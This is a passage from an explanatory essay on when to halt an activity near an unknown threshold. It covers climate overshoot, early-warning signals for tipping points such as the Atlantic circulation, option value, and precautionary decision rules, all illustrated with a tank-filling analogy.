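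The 30-year case is also far from what now looks achievable. Ritchie, Steinert and colleagues report that a return to 1.5 degrees by 2100 seems feasible only from a peak of up to about 1.8 degrees, because people can remove only so much carbon dioxide from the air. Current policies lead to about 2.6 degrees. The review recommends keeping the peak below 2 degrees, returning below 1.5 degrees within this century, and then going down to around 1 degree, though even that may be too late for coral reefs.

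Steinert, one of the review's lead authors, told The Ecologist that shortening an overshoot is arguably even more important than lowering its peak. This fits the law, in which the time over the threshold is squared and the excess is not. But Steinert added that a higher peak also makes a longer overshoot likely, so duration and peak are hard to separate in practice.

Other pressures can make an overshoot more dangerous. Deforestation may lower the threshold for the Amazon, and pollution and overfishing may lower it for coral reefs. One part of the climate can also push another over its threshold. In *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026) extend the law to a slow system that affects a fast one, such as the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic circulation. Depending on how strongly the two are linked, the slow system's collapse may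 leave the fast one below its threshold, push it over briefly without lasting harm, or tip it as well. Their criterion applies only when the influence runs one way, and they illustrate it with simple models.

### Greenland

*Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* (Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues, 2023) used two detailed ice-sheet models instead of simple equations. The threshold for losing the ice sheet was 1.7 degrees of global warming in one model and 2.3 degrees in the other. The simulated temperature rose until 2100 and then fell over 100 to 10,000 years, depending on the simulation.

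The ice sheet survived in both models if warming was back at 1.5 degrees or less by 2200, even after a peak of more than 6 degrees. It added less than a metre to sea level in the long run. The peak made little difference because the ice had hardly begun to respond.

Slower cooling did far more damage. When the temperature returned to 0.5 degrees above the pre-industrial level within 500 years, the ice sheet added at most about half a metre to sea level before it regrew. When the return took 1,000 years, it added up to 1.25 metres. When it took 5,000 years or more, the whole ice sheet could melt before growing back, so even a reversible overshoot could raise the sea by about 7 metres.

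In one of the models, the ice did not recover fully after a long overshoot, even when the temperature settled up to half a degree below the threshold. After such an overshoot, the temperature may therefore have to fall well below the threshold for the ice to grow back.

Bochow and colleagues don't claim to know the exact threshold, and they warn that the safe range would be much smaller if the Arctic warms faster than they assumed. But their results weaken the case for fatalism about Greenland. Liski and Salanié note that believing the threshold has already been crossed could justify putting economic growth first. That conclusion depends on assuming, as they do, that a crossing can't be undone. If cooling within a few centuries can save most of the ice, even someone sure that the world has crossed the threshold has a strong reason to bring the temperature back down.

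### When an overshoot justifies a later halt

If a system can survive a brief overshoot, the operator may be able to order a halt later than staying below the threshold would require. Waiting makes sense when the system responds slowly, the level can come down quickly, and the damage in the meantime is small compared with the value of the extra time above the threshold.

If the water stops rising only after it has passed the seam, an operator without a drain has just postponed the burst. An operator with a drain has to allow for both the lag before the water stops rising and the time needed to bring it back below the seam. For the climate, the drain would be carbon dioxide removal on a scale that nobody has yet achieved. An operator who relies on a drain that doesn't exist yet may discover too late that it is slower than planned.

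Planning an overshoot is also hard when the threshold's location is unknown. Suppose a planner believes the threshold is at 2.5 degrees and lets the temperature peak at 3 degrees. If the threshold is really at 2 degrees, the excess is twice as large as planned, and on the same smooth path the time above the threshold is about 40% longer. M × T² is then four times as large as intended. The planner may also see no sign of the mistake until it is too late to correct it.

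For these reasons, it is usually better to treat the tolerance for overshoot as a reserve against mistakes than as extra room to use. An operator who aims to stop below the seam and misses can still use the reserve to recover. If the plan already uses it up, a slow valve or a wrong estimate can turn a temporary crossing into a permanent one. Planning to use part of it is easier to defend when stopping early would mean giving up a great deal and people have already tested the system's response and the means of retreat.

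When the 2021 study appeared, the researcher Lade told Mongabay that people could easily misread it as saying that climate action could wait for a century or more. Cox, who co-wrote the study, concluded instead that "there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change". Cox's reading fits the mathematics better, because once a slow system has crossed its threshold, each year of delay in turning back leaves less time to reverse the crossing.

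## Whether a warning can come in time

The operator could carry on until something shows that the threshold is near, instead of choosing a stopping level in advance. AI developers do this if they rely on evaluations to reveal dangerous capabilities. The operator can gain more this way than with any fixed stopping level, but only if the warning comes early enough.

Suppose the tank wall starts to creak once the water is within 20 centimetres of the seam. The water rises 2 centimetres a minute, and another 10 centimetres run in after the order to close the valve. If the operator takes three minutes to recognise the creaking, the water rises 16 centimetres after the creaking starts and stops 4 centimetres below the seam. If the seam is equally likely to be at any height and a flood does no damage (K = 0), waiting for the creaking is worth about 45 centimetres on average, compared with 25 for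 the best fixed level. But if the operator takes six minutes, the water rises 22 centimetres and the tank always bursts. Halving the flow would prevent the burst, because the water would then rise only 11 centimetres.

The warning has to start far enough below the threshold that the level won't reach the threshold during detection and the lag. If the level rises at full speed until it stops, the warning must come before the threshold by more than the detection time plus the lag.

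### How quickly an alarm can react

Statisticians have studied since the 1950s how quickly an observer can detect a change in noisy data. Readings arrive one at a time, and at some unknown moment their average shifts. Requiring stronger evidence before sounding an alarm reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, describes this trade-off as the field's fundamental problem.

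The cumulative-sum procedure, which Page introduced in 1954, uses a running score. Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 1 and their average may shift from 0 to 1. After each reading, the observer adds the reading minus 0.5 to the score, and resets the score to zero if it turns negative. The amount added averages −0.5 before the shift, so the score stays near zero, and 0.5 afterward, so the score tends to rise. The observer raises the alarm when the score reaches a chosen level.

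A height of 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, keeps false alarms to about one per 100 readings or fewer. Rising by 0.5 per reading, the score takes about 9 readings to get there after the shift. In general,

average delay ≈ ln(readings between false alarms) / information per reading

The information per reading measures how well one reading distinguishes the new state from the old. For normally distributed readings whose average shifts by s standard deviations, it is s²/2. The approximation works best when false alarms are rare.

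| Size of the shift | Delay with one false alarm per 100 readings | With one per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 147 | 221 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 5 readings to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. Halving the shift has a much larger effect, making the delay four times as long.

A better alarm would not help much. Lorden proved in 1971 that Page's procedure has close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare. According to *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022), Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is the best possible by Lorden's measure, however rare the false alarms. Shiryaev studied the case where observers can say in advance how likely the change is at each moment. The best rule is then to sound the alarm once the probability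 that the change has happened passes a set level.

*Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* also points out that these measures may not suit cases where a late detection is as bad as none. The tank is such a case. A detector that takes 9 readings on average will sometimes take 15, which is too late if the tank bursts after 12.

All these procedures detect a change that has already happened, so they can give advance warning only if something measurable changes before the threshold is reached. If nothing changes until the water passes the seam, even the best detector can only detect the crossing after it happens, which helps only if the system can survive a brief overshoot.

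### Critical slowing down

A marble in a deep bowl rolls back quickly after a nudge. If the bowl flattens, the marble takes longer to return and wanders further from the middle. Many systems behave similarly as they approach a tipping point, and researchers call this slow recovery "critical slowing down". They look for it in the variance of a series of measurements and in its autocorrelation, which measures how closely each reading resembles the one before.

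If a system recovers from small disturbances at a rate α, its variance is proportional to 1/α, and readings taken a time Δt apart have an autocorrelation of exp(−αΔt). In the standard model of a tipping point, α is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold. Suppose α starts at 0.5 a year, so that yearly readings have an autocorrelation of 0.61. When the system has covered three quarters of the distance, α has only halved, the autocorrelation has risen to 0.78, and the variance has doubled. The variance doubles again only when the system has covered 94% of the distance. The rise in variance and autocorrelation is therefore faint for most of the approach, when a warning would be most useful.

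*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) calculates when a rise in variance becomes detectable. In its model, fitted to North Atlantic sea temperatures, an observer with a 50-year window of data can detect the rise from about 60 years before the threshold. From about 20 years before, the signal is no longer a reliable guide, because a random fluctuation could easily tip the system before it reaches the threshold.

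The warning would reach a government later than these figures suggest. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen date each signal to the middle of its 50-year window, so the window for the earliest signal ends only about 35 years before the threshold. That leaves too little time to complete the moderate energy transition described earlier, which takes 43 years, but enough for the fast one, which takes about 17.

Some systems tip without slowing down first. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, list the conditions the method needs. The system must approach a suitable kind of tipping point slowly and with a steady trend, random disturbances must be small and simple, and the data must be good enough. A large shock can tip a system that still recovers quickly, and so can a change too fast for the system to follow.

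The rate of warming may affect whether the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) collapses. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) estimates that a collapse could begin at about 2.5 degrees of warming, well below an earlier estimate of 4 degrees, if the world warms that much by 2060. That would require warming of 0.29 degrees a decade, within the projected range of 0.27 to 0.36.

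The signal can also appear when no threshold is near. Du Plessis and colleagues note that filling gaps in a record, smoothing it or merging data from different instruments can change its variance and autocorrelation. Deep-learning models trained on simulated tipping points may give earlier warnings but are still prone to false alarms, especially on systems unlike those in their training data.

### Tests on a fishery and a lake

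*Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) tested whether such warnings come early enough for managers to act. It simulated a lake fishery that can shift abruptly to a different, lasting state. In one version the cause was too much angling, which managers can cut quickly, and in the other it was the loss of shoreline habitat, which they can restore only gradually.

The warning indicators rose sharply only once the shift had begun. Managers could still avert the shift then by cutting angling at once, but not by restoring the shoreline, which would have had to start at least 45 years before the shift, according to Environmental Research Web (2009). Biggs and colleagues recommend research into critical indicator levels at which managers should act, rather than into methods that only detect that an indicator is changing.

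*Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems* (Contamin and Ellison, 2009) compares how much warning managers need with how much indicators give. It uses a model of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where too much phosphorus can turn clear water murky and full of algae. Once the water contains enough phosphorus, the sediment starts to release more, and this feedback drives the shift. In the model, the phosphorus comes either from a factory pipe or from farm soil.

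For the pipe, 30 years' notice was enough even for managers who waited 10 years and then took another 50 to halve the phosphorus entering the lake, and the best indicators gave reliable warnings up to 40 years ahead. For the farm soil, managers needed at least 35 years' notice even if they acted at once and stopped all new inputs within two years. Slow managers needed at least 70 years, but the best indicators were reliable only up to 5 years ahead.

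The farm soil goes on releasing phosphorus long after farmers stop adding any, which lengthens the lag. Runoff from the soil also varies with the weather, and this noise hides the signal. Better statistics can help with the noise but can't shorten the lag.

These tests probably favour the indicators. Contamin and Ellison knew which feedback would cause the shift and chose indicators to suit it. They could also run the model hundreds of times to set the alarm's sensitivity, whereas the manager of a real lake sees only one history. But their definition of a reliable warning counted a late warning as five times as bad as a premature one. A manager who worried less about late warnings might accept an indicator that they rejected.

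### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

Instruments have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. The variance and autocorrelation had risen, and they extrapolated the trend to the point where the circulation would lose its stability. Their preprint put the most likely date at 2057, with a 95% interval from 2034 to 2128. The published paper gave an interval of 2025 to 2095, which a correction changed to 2037 to 2109.

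Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, argued that nobody can reliably predict tipping dates from historical data. They objected to the assumptions behind the extrapolation and to using a single temperature series to represent a complex system of currents.

Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, tested the method. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's equation always contains a tipping point, so fitting it to data always produces a date. Morr and colleagues replaced it with a slightly more flexible equation that allows a tipping point but does not require one. The new equation fitted the data at least as well and predicted that the circulation would keep weakening smoothly. They then used it to generate 1,000 artificial records that led to no collapse.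 The original method still predicted collapses from these records, mostly around the middle of this century.

The dates also depend on a statistical penalty that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen placed on one of the model's parameters. Without the penalty, the 95% interval runs from 2042 to 2834, or to 5108 with an improved calculation. Replacing the penalty with a milder assumption gives an interval of 2055 to 2512.

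The early ends of these intervals differ by less than twenty years, while the late ends differ by thousands of years. All the intervals assume that a tipping point lies ahead, and the temperature data cannot show whether one does. The dispute therefore matters even to someone who cares most about the early end when deciding when to act. Morr and colleagues do not deny that the circulation could collapse, or that it may already have become less stable.

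Scientists also disagree about whether the signal is real. Ben Yami, Blaschke and colleagues (2026), in *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation*, found no slowing down in most climate-model simulations of 1850 to 2014. They infer that nothing else in that period produces the signal, so the signal in the real ocean probably reflects a change in the circulation. *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (2026) explains the signal's absence from the simulations differently. Random fluctuations may be able to tip the circulation, and the climate may be changing too fast for slowing down to be a useful sign. If so, the absence of a signal would not be reassuring either.

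Direct measurements will not settle the question soon. *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* reports that detecting a long-term trend in the circulation probably takes 30 to 70 years of continuous data. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found warning signs up to 250 years before collapse in a detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

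A warning sign based on the physics of the circulation may work better than a purely statistical one. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) found that the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic reaches a minimum before a simulated collapse. Estimates for the real ocean suggest that the circulation is heading toward collapse. But according to *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic*, physical signs also need several decades of data.

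### When a forecast changes the decision

A forecast that a system will tip some day can never be proved wrong. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore argue that a forecast should cover a fixed period, such as the next 20 to 50 years for the AMOC. They also want researchers to test forecasting methods on systems that did not tip as well as on systems that did. Testing only on collapses shows how often a warning came first, but not how often the same warning appears when no collapse follows.

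Suppose a system has a 10% chance of tipping within the forecast period. A detector gives a warning for 70% of systems that will tip and 20% of those that will not. Out of 1,000 such systems, 70 will tip after a warning and 180 will produce a false alarm. The chance of tipping is therefore 28% after a warning and 4% without one.

An action that would certainly prevent tipping is worthwhile when the chance of tipping is greater than the action's cost divided by the loss it prevents. With this detector, a warning affects the decision only for actions that cost between 4% and 28% of the loss. An action that costs less is worth taking even without a warning, and one that costs more is not worth taking even with one. Du Plessis and colleagues make the same point about the extreme case of an action with no cost, which people should take without waiting for a warning.

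An action prevents tipping only if it takes effect in time. Du Plessis and colleagues count both the time needed to decide and the time before the action starts to work. In the AMOC example, a government that spent 20 years of a 35-year warning debating would no longer have time to complete even the fast energy transition.

### Where to stop with an unreliable warning

An operator with an unreliable detector can still use it, but should also set a limit on the water level. Let q be the chance that a warning comes early enough for the operator to stop just below the seam. If the seam is equally likely to be anywhere and there are no false alarms, the best limit is

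[100 − K(1 − q)] / (2 − q)

The operator stops there if no warning has come.

| Chance of a timely warning, q | Best limit, K = 0 | Best limit, K = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 20 |
| 30% | 59 | 34 |
| 50% | 67 | 47 |
| 80% | 83 | 73 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

With flood damage of 60 and a detector that works half the time, an operator who stops at 47 gains 16 centimetres on average. An operator who sets no limit and relies on the warning loses 5 centimetres on average, which is worse than leaving the tank empty. As before, the command to stop has to come below the limit by the length of the overrun.

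The operator doesn't need to know exactly how good the detector is. An operator who thinks the detector is equally likely to work perfectly or not at all should choose the same limit as one whose detector is known to catch half of all seams. But the operator should assign a low q to a detector that nobody has tested on a similar tank. False alarms also make a detector less useful, since each one stops the filling until the operator has checked the wall.

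A warning that comes too late to stop the water counts as a miss, so q depends on the valve as well as the detector. With a faster valve, more warnings come in time, which raises the best limit. With a very slow valve, q can be close to zero even if the detector always goes off before the wall splits. For the phosphorus from farm soil, reliable warnings came about 5 years ahead and managers needed at least 35 years' notice, so they should set their limit as if they had no indicator.

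## The value of waiting to learn

An operator can also pause to learn more, for example by having someone X-ray the tank wall. The basic stopping rule leaves out this reason to pause because it assumes the operator learns only whether the tank has burst.

Suppose an activity can run in two periods and yields a benefit of 10 in each. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case running it at all causes a single loss of 100. Running it in both periods yields 20 and has an expected loss of 20, so it is worth 0, the same as stopping for good. Now suppose that research will show by the second period whether the activity is dangerous. Halting for the first period and resuming only if the activity proves safe has an 80% chance of yielding 10 and otherwise yields nothing, so it is worth 8. Someone who runs the activity in the first period cannot use the research to avoid the loss, because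 any harm is done before the results arrive.

The 8 is the option value of halting, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Whether this gain justifies halting depends on how likely the danger is.

| Chance of danger | Run in both periods | Halt, learn, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 9.5 |
| 11% | 9 | 8.9 |
| 15% | 5 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 8 |
| 40% | −20 | 6 |

Someone who does not expect to learn more should run the activity if the chance of danger is below 20%, but someone who expects to find out whether the danger exists should run it only if the chance is below about 11%. At 5%, halting would still bring useful information, but it would also give up a gain of 10 from an activity that is very likely to be harmless.

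The information also has to be reliable enough to act on. If the research misses a dangerous activity 30% of the time, the halt in the original example is worth 2.6 instead of 8. If it misses more than 44%, the activity is too dangerous to resume even after a clean result, so the research can't change the decision and is worth nothing. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) argues that, in general, the prospect of news favours keeping options open only if the news could be either good or bad.

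### Wild land and perennial corn

The idea comes from two 1974 works, one by Claude Henry and the other, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Arrow and Fisher. Arrow and Fisher considered a planner deciding whether to develop a piece of wild land. Development is permanent, and the planner will later know more about what the land is worth in its natural state.

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) compares the value of leaving land wild with and without the prospect of learning more. If no information is coming, the land's future value is the larger of two averages, one for developing it later and one for preserving it. If information is coming, the planner can pick the better use in each case, so the future value is the average of the larger amounts, which is never lower and usually higher. Land that is already developed has the same expected value either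 way, so the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for leaving land wild.

Fisher and Hanemann's partly hypothetical example is a wild relative of corn that researchers found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial and immune to several major corn viruses, and breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow. They put the expected future benefits at $3.1 billion if the land is developed and $0.8 billion if it is preserved. Even so, the option value is $328 million, so the planner should develop the land now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the chance to learn would develop it for any immediate gain.

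A halt can have a positive option value and still be the worse choice. At a 5% chance of danger in the two-period example, the prospect of learning adds 4.5 to the value of a halt, but running the activity is still better by 5.5. When the economist Freeman disputed that option value is always positive, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied in *Quasi-Option Value* that Freeman had confused it with the net advantage of preservation. Economists have used "option value" for both quantities. According to Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Arrow and Fisher's version measures the value of learning if the land is preserved, while the version used in investment theory measures the net value of preserving it.

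### Learning by waiting and learning by going further

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not the planner developed the land. Biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without clearing its habitat, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann accept that when development is the only way to learn, the argument for waiting does not apply and the case for some development is stronger.

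How much development the value of learning justifies depends on how much is needed to get the answer. Suppose that research cannot show whether the activity in the example is dangerous, but a trial at a tenth of the scale can. The trial yields 1 and causes a loss of 10 if the activity is dangerous. Running the trial first, and the full activity only if it proves safe, is worth 1 − 2 + 8 = 7. Stopping without a trial and going straight to full scale are each worth 0. The trial is worthwhile if the loss it might cause is less than 45. If even a small trial could cause the full loss of 100, it would be better to stop.

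Fisher and Hanemann believe that learning without development is often the more relevant case, because the main uncertainty is usually about the environment rather than the profits. That may be less true of unknown thresholds. If the tank's wall creaks only when the water is within 20 centimetres of the seam, an operator who stops at 40 centimetres will hear nothing from a seam at 80, however long they wait. A halt helps if someone can examine the wall during it, or if earlier steps may have done hidden damage that would show with time. If the only way to learn is to let in more water, the operator should consider smaller steps instead.

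### When there are more than two choices

In the examples so far, the choice has mostly been between going ahead fully and halting. If intermediate levels of activity are also possible, the prospect of better information may raise or lower the best level today. In 1980, Larry Epstein published a general condition for determining which it does, and *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains it.

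The prospect of learning can lower or raise the best level of activity today, depending on how the effect of one more unit on future value varies with beliefs about the danger. Better information replaces a middling belief with a mix of more confident ones. If the effect on future value is a concave function of beliefs (one that curves downwards), this mix lowers its average, so the best level today falls. If the function is convex, the best level rises. In the two-period example, the prospect of learning favours doing less, because running the activity in the first period lowers future value by 10 if no information is coming, but by 18 if it is, since it also destroys the option worth 8.

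Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study a case where the answer is less obvious. People use a product in two periods and suffer harm in the second, in proportion to their total use. Before the second period, scientists learn more about how toxic the product is.

Better science has two opposing effects on how much people should use at first. They will be able to match later use to the danger, so they can expect to be better off, which gives them less reason to hold back now. But their later exposure will also depend more on what the scientists find, and people who prepare for an uncertain future will use less now. Gollier and colleagues measure the first effect by risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, and the second by "prudence", P = −v‴/v″, where v is the value people place on consumption in the second period. They find that better information calls for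 more caution today only if

P > 2A

In a common family of preferences, a single number γ measures a person's risk aversion relative to their consumption c. A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so the condition holds only if γ is less than 1. At exactly 1, better information makes no difference. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition gives little practical guidance. In a numerical example with γ at 0.5, better information cuts first-period use from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if people can't remove the toxic substance faster than it decays. With γ at 2 and no such constraint, better information raises first-period use.

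Narain and colleagues object that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the prospect of learning may favour caution even when P is less than 2A. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) finds that only a restricted class of preferences appears to guarantee this result for every possible signal. Both findings can be true, because the result can hold in many cases without being guaranteed for every signal.

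The condition matters most for harm that builds up gradually, such as harm from repeated exposure to asbestos, because people can partly make up for high use now by cutting back later. When the harm cannot be made up for in this way, as when an operator has split the tank and using less water won't help, the case for waiting in the two-period example holds even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

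### Money sunk in prevention

Prevention can be irreversible too. A power company that installs equipment to clean its exhaust gases can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes how the prospect of learning is a reason to emit less now, in case the damage is permanent, but also a reason to invest less in pollution control, in case the investment is wasted.

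Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives an example where the second reason is stronger. A government can spend an unrecoverable $2 billion to permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and 2% of the stock disappears annually. The harm per ton changes unpredictably, with a volatility of 20% a year.

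An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the policy once the harm reaches $16 a ton. At $20, adopting it would bring a net gain of $0.5 billion, but keeping the option to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion, because the harm might fall and make the expense unnecessary. The government should therefore wait until the harm reaches $32 a ton, or about $60 if the volatility is 40%.

Longer-lasting pollution makes earlier action worthwhile. If the pollutant never disappeared, the government should act once the harm reaches about $21 a ton. Even then, uncertainty would double the level of harm that justifies action, because adopting the policy commits the government to the whole cost at once, while waiting another month adds only a month's emissions.

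That comparison depends on the harm growing smoothly. Near a threshold, one more month of delay can cause most of the damage. Pindyck also assumes that the government can never recover any of the policy's cost, and acknowledges that this may be extreme. An order to close a valve costs little to reverse, so the argument for delaying it is much weaker. Saphores and Carr reach a different conclusion in a model of environmental uncertainty. In their model, small uncertainty has no simple effect on when to act, but if the uncertainty is large enough, emissions should be cut immediately.

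### Acting while the costs are still unclear

In Pindyck's model, the government knows the average trend in the harm per ton. Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, assume it doesn't. The social cost of each unit of pollution may be rising, because warming does more and more damage, or falling, because technology makes it easier to cope. The government watches the cost fluctuate and updates the probability that the trend is upward. It can pay a fixed amount at any time to cut emissions permanently.

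The best policy is to act as soon as that probability passes a certain confidence level. If pollution is already very harmful at the start, the planner may need little confidence and should usually act at once. If it does little harm, the planner may never become confident enough to act.

The required confidence level rises over time. Basei and colleagues interpret this as a growing reluctance to rush as more information comes in. Judging from the mathematics, it may also rise because, as time passes, the same degree of confidence goes with a smaller benefit from acting. With a volatility of 20% a year, for example, a planner who is exactly as unsure after 20 years as at the start must have seen the cost of each unit of pollution fall by about a third.

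Two kinds of uncertainty have opposite effects on timing in this model. Larger random swings in the cost make the planner act later on average, partly because they hide the trend. A wider gap between the rising and falling trends makes the planner act sooner on average, because the planner can tell them apart sooner. But these averages include only the cases in which the planner eventually acts, and a wider gap also makes it more likely that the planner never acts.

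The planner in the model learns at the same rate before and after adopting the policy, but can't use what they learn afterwards. If the planner could easily lift the policy, it would make sense to adopt it with less confidence.

### Whether halts get lifted

The two-period example assumes that whoever ordered the halt will lift it if the activity proves safe. If the halt becomes permanent with probability q, it is worth only 8(1 − q), which is still more than the 0 from running the activity. But if the chance of danger is 15%, running the activity is worth 5 and halting it is worth 8.5(1 − q), so the halt is better only if q is below about 41%. Some people in the debate about pausing AI also fear that a halt would never end.

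Some halts do end on schedule. In July 1974, a committee of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The committee worried that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape from laboratories. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the risk, but the most dangerous experiments stayed on hold. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later.

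This pause had several advantages. It covered a short list of experiments, the request for it called for a meeting to decide what to do next, and many of the scientists who took part wanted to get back to work. They had not measured the danger by the time they met. The pause mainly gave them time to agree on safeguards, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which in effect meant planning smaller steps. Much of the reassuring evidence came from later work under those safeguards.

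Bans on nuclear power have lasted much longer. In 1978, Austrians narrowly voted against starting up a finished plant at Zwentendorf. Parliament banned nuclear power the same year, and the plant never opened. In 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to permanently dispose of their most dangerous waste. The United States has still not opened a permanent disposal site for spent fuel from its power plants. Other countries have changed course, but slowly. Sweden decided to phase out nuclear power after a referendum in 1980 and lifted its ban on new reactors in 2010. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003 and repealed it in 2025.

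A long halt is not necessarily a mistake. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and rejected a return to it in 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. Many presumably thought the new information justified keeping the halt. The moratorium on northern cod also outlasted its planned end, largely because estimates of the stock stayed low. Only halts that continue after the activity has proved safe enough to resume should count towards q, and people still disagree about whether nuclear power has. A handful of cases can't provide a reliable figure for q, but they do show that we can't assume it is zero. Pindyck also thinks governments are unlikely to be able to revise major environmental regulations often, because agreement on them is so hard to reach.

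Even a temporary halt may be expensive to reverse. Scientists who postpone an experiment can start it a year later with the same equipment, but a country that closes its reactors loses trained staff and suppliers, and may have dismantled the plants by the time it decides to restart them. If restarting the activity in the two-period example costs 5, the halt is worth 4 instead of 8.

A fixed end date makes a halt less likely to last forever, but the halt may end before the research is finished. In the original example, a halt is worth 4.4 if there is a 20% chance that it ends too soon and the activity resumes unchecked, compared with 6.4 if there is a 20% chance that it becomes permanent. If the chance of danger is below 10%, a halt that never ends is worse than one that ends too soon. An expiry date therefore suits activities that are probably safe. For more dangerous ones, it is better to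 set a date for reviewing the evidence and keep the halt in place until someone decides to lift it.

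## Deciding without agreed probabilities

Most of the stopping levels so far have come from a distribution F, which describes where the seam might be. Suppose now that three engineers give the operator three different distributions, each with respectable reasons, and that no test can settle which one to use before the operator has to decide when to close the valve.

### Weak and strong precaution

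In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This is a weak form of the precautionary principle. An operator who accepts it cannot justify filling the tank further merely on the grounds that nobody has proved the seam is near, but can still argue that the water is worth the risk, because the principle covers only "cost-effective" measures.

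Strong forms of the precautionary principle require protective action. Under the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential harm. This rule would keep the valve shut until someone found the seam.

The safe minimum standard lies between the two. In 1952 the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed that people should keep living resources out of the zone where their decline becomes irreversible. Richard Bishop added an exception in 1978 for cases where this would cost society an unacceptable amount. Anyone who wants to go below the standard has to show that the exception applies, so conservationists do not have to prove that keeping to the standard pays. But applying it still requires an estimate of where the dangerous zone begins, which the operator lacks.

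### Three rules for the tank

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a flood does as much harm as 60 centimetres of water does good (K = 60), and the seam could be anywhere from 0 to 100. Any filling could then end in a burst and a loss of 60, while an empty tank loses nothing, so the operator should not start. If the seam could not be lower than 10, the operator should fill the tank to 10. Under maximin, the operator always fills the tank to the lowest possible height of the seam, however unlikely that height is.

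Minimax regret compares each result with what the operator could have had by knowing the seam's height. An operator who stops at x and then learns that the seam was at 100 has missed 100 − x. If the seam was just below x, the operator has lost nearly x centimetres of water and also has to pay for the flood, so the regret is x + K. Stopping higher reduces the first regret and increases the second. The largest possible regret is therefore smallest where the two are equal:

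100 − x = x + K, so x = 50 − K/2

With K = 60, the operator should stop at 20, the same level as for an even distribution. The two levels match for any range of heights. In this example, someone who uses minimax regret acts as if every possible height were equally likely, without having claimed that.

A third approach is to keep several distributions and judge each plan by the one under which it does worst. Suppose the engineers agree that the seam is equally likely to be at any height up to some limit, but put that limit anywhere from 80 to 100. A limit of 80 is the worst case for every plan, so the operator should stop at 10. Giving equal weight to the worst and best distributions raises the stopping level to about 14. Or the operator might accept the even distribution up to 100, but allow some chance that it is worthless and assume the worst in that case. The best level then stays at 20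 as long as this chance is below 1 in 16. If the chance is higher, the operator should not start.

The table shows how the first two rules depend on the range of possible heights, again with K = 60. The last row is for a taller tank.

| Where the seam could be | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | do not start | 20 |
| 10 to 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 30 to 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 0 to 80 | do not start | 10 |
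| 0 to 200 | do not start | 70 |

Maximin depends only on the bottom of the range, and minimax regret mostly on the top. Suppose the operator of the taller tank thinks there is a 5% chance that the seam is in the upper half. If the probability is spread evenly within each half, the best level is about 23. Minimax regret gives 70, where the tank has a two in three chance of bursting and the operator loses 16 centimetres on average. Neither rule needs probabilities, but someone has to decide which heights count as possible, and that decision can matter as much as the choice of probabilities would.

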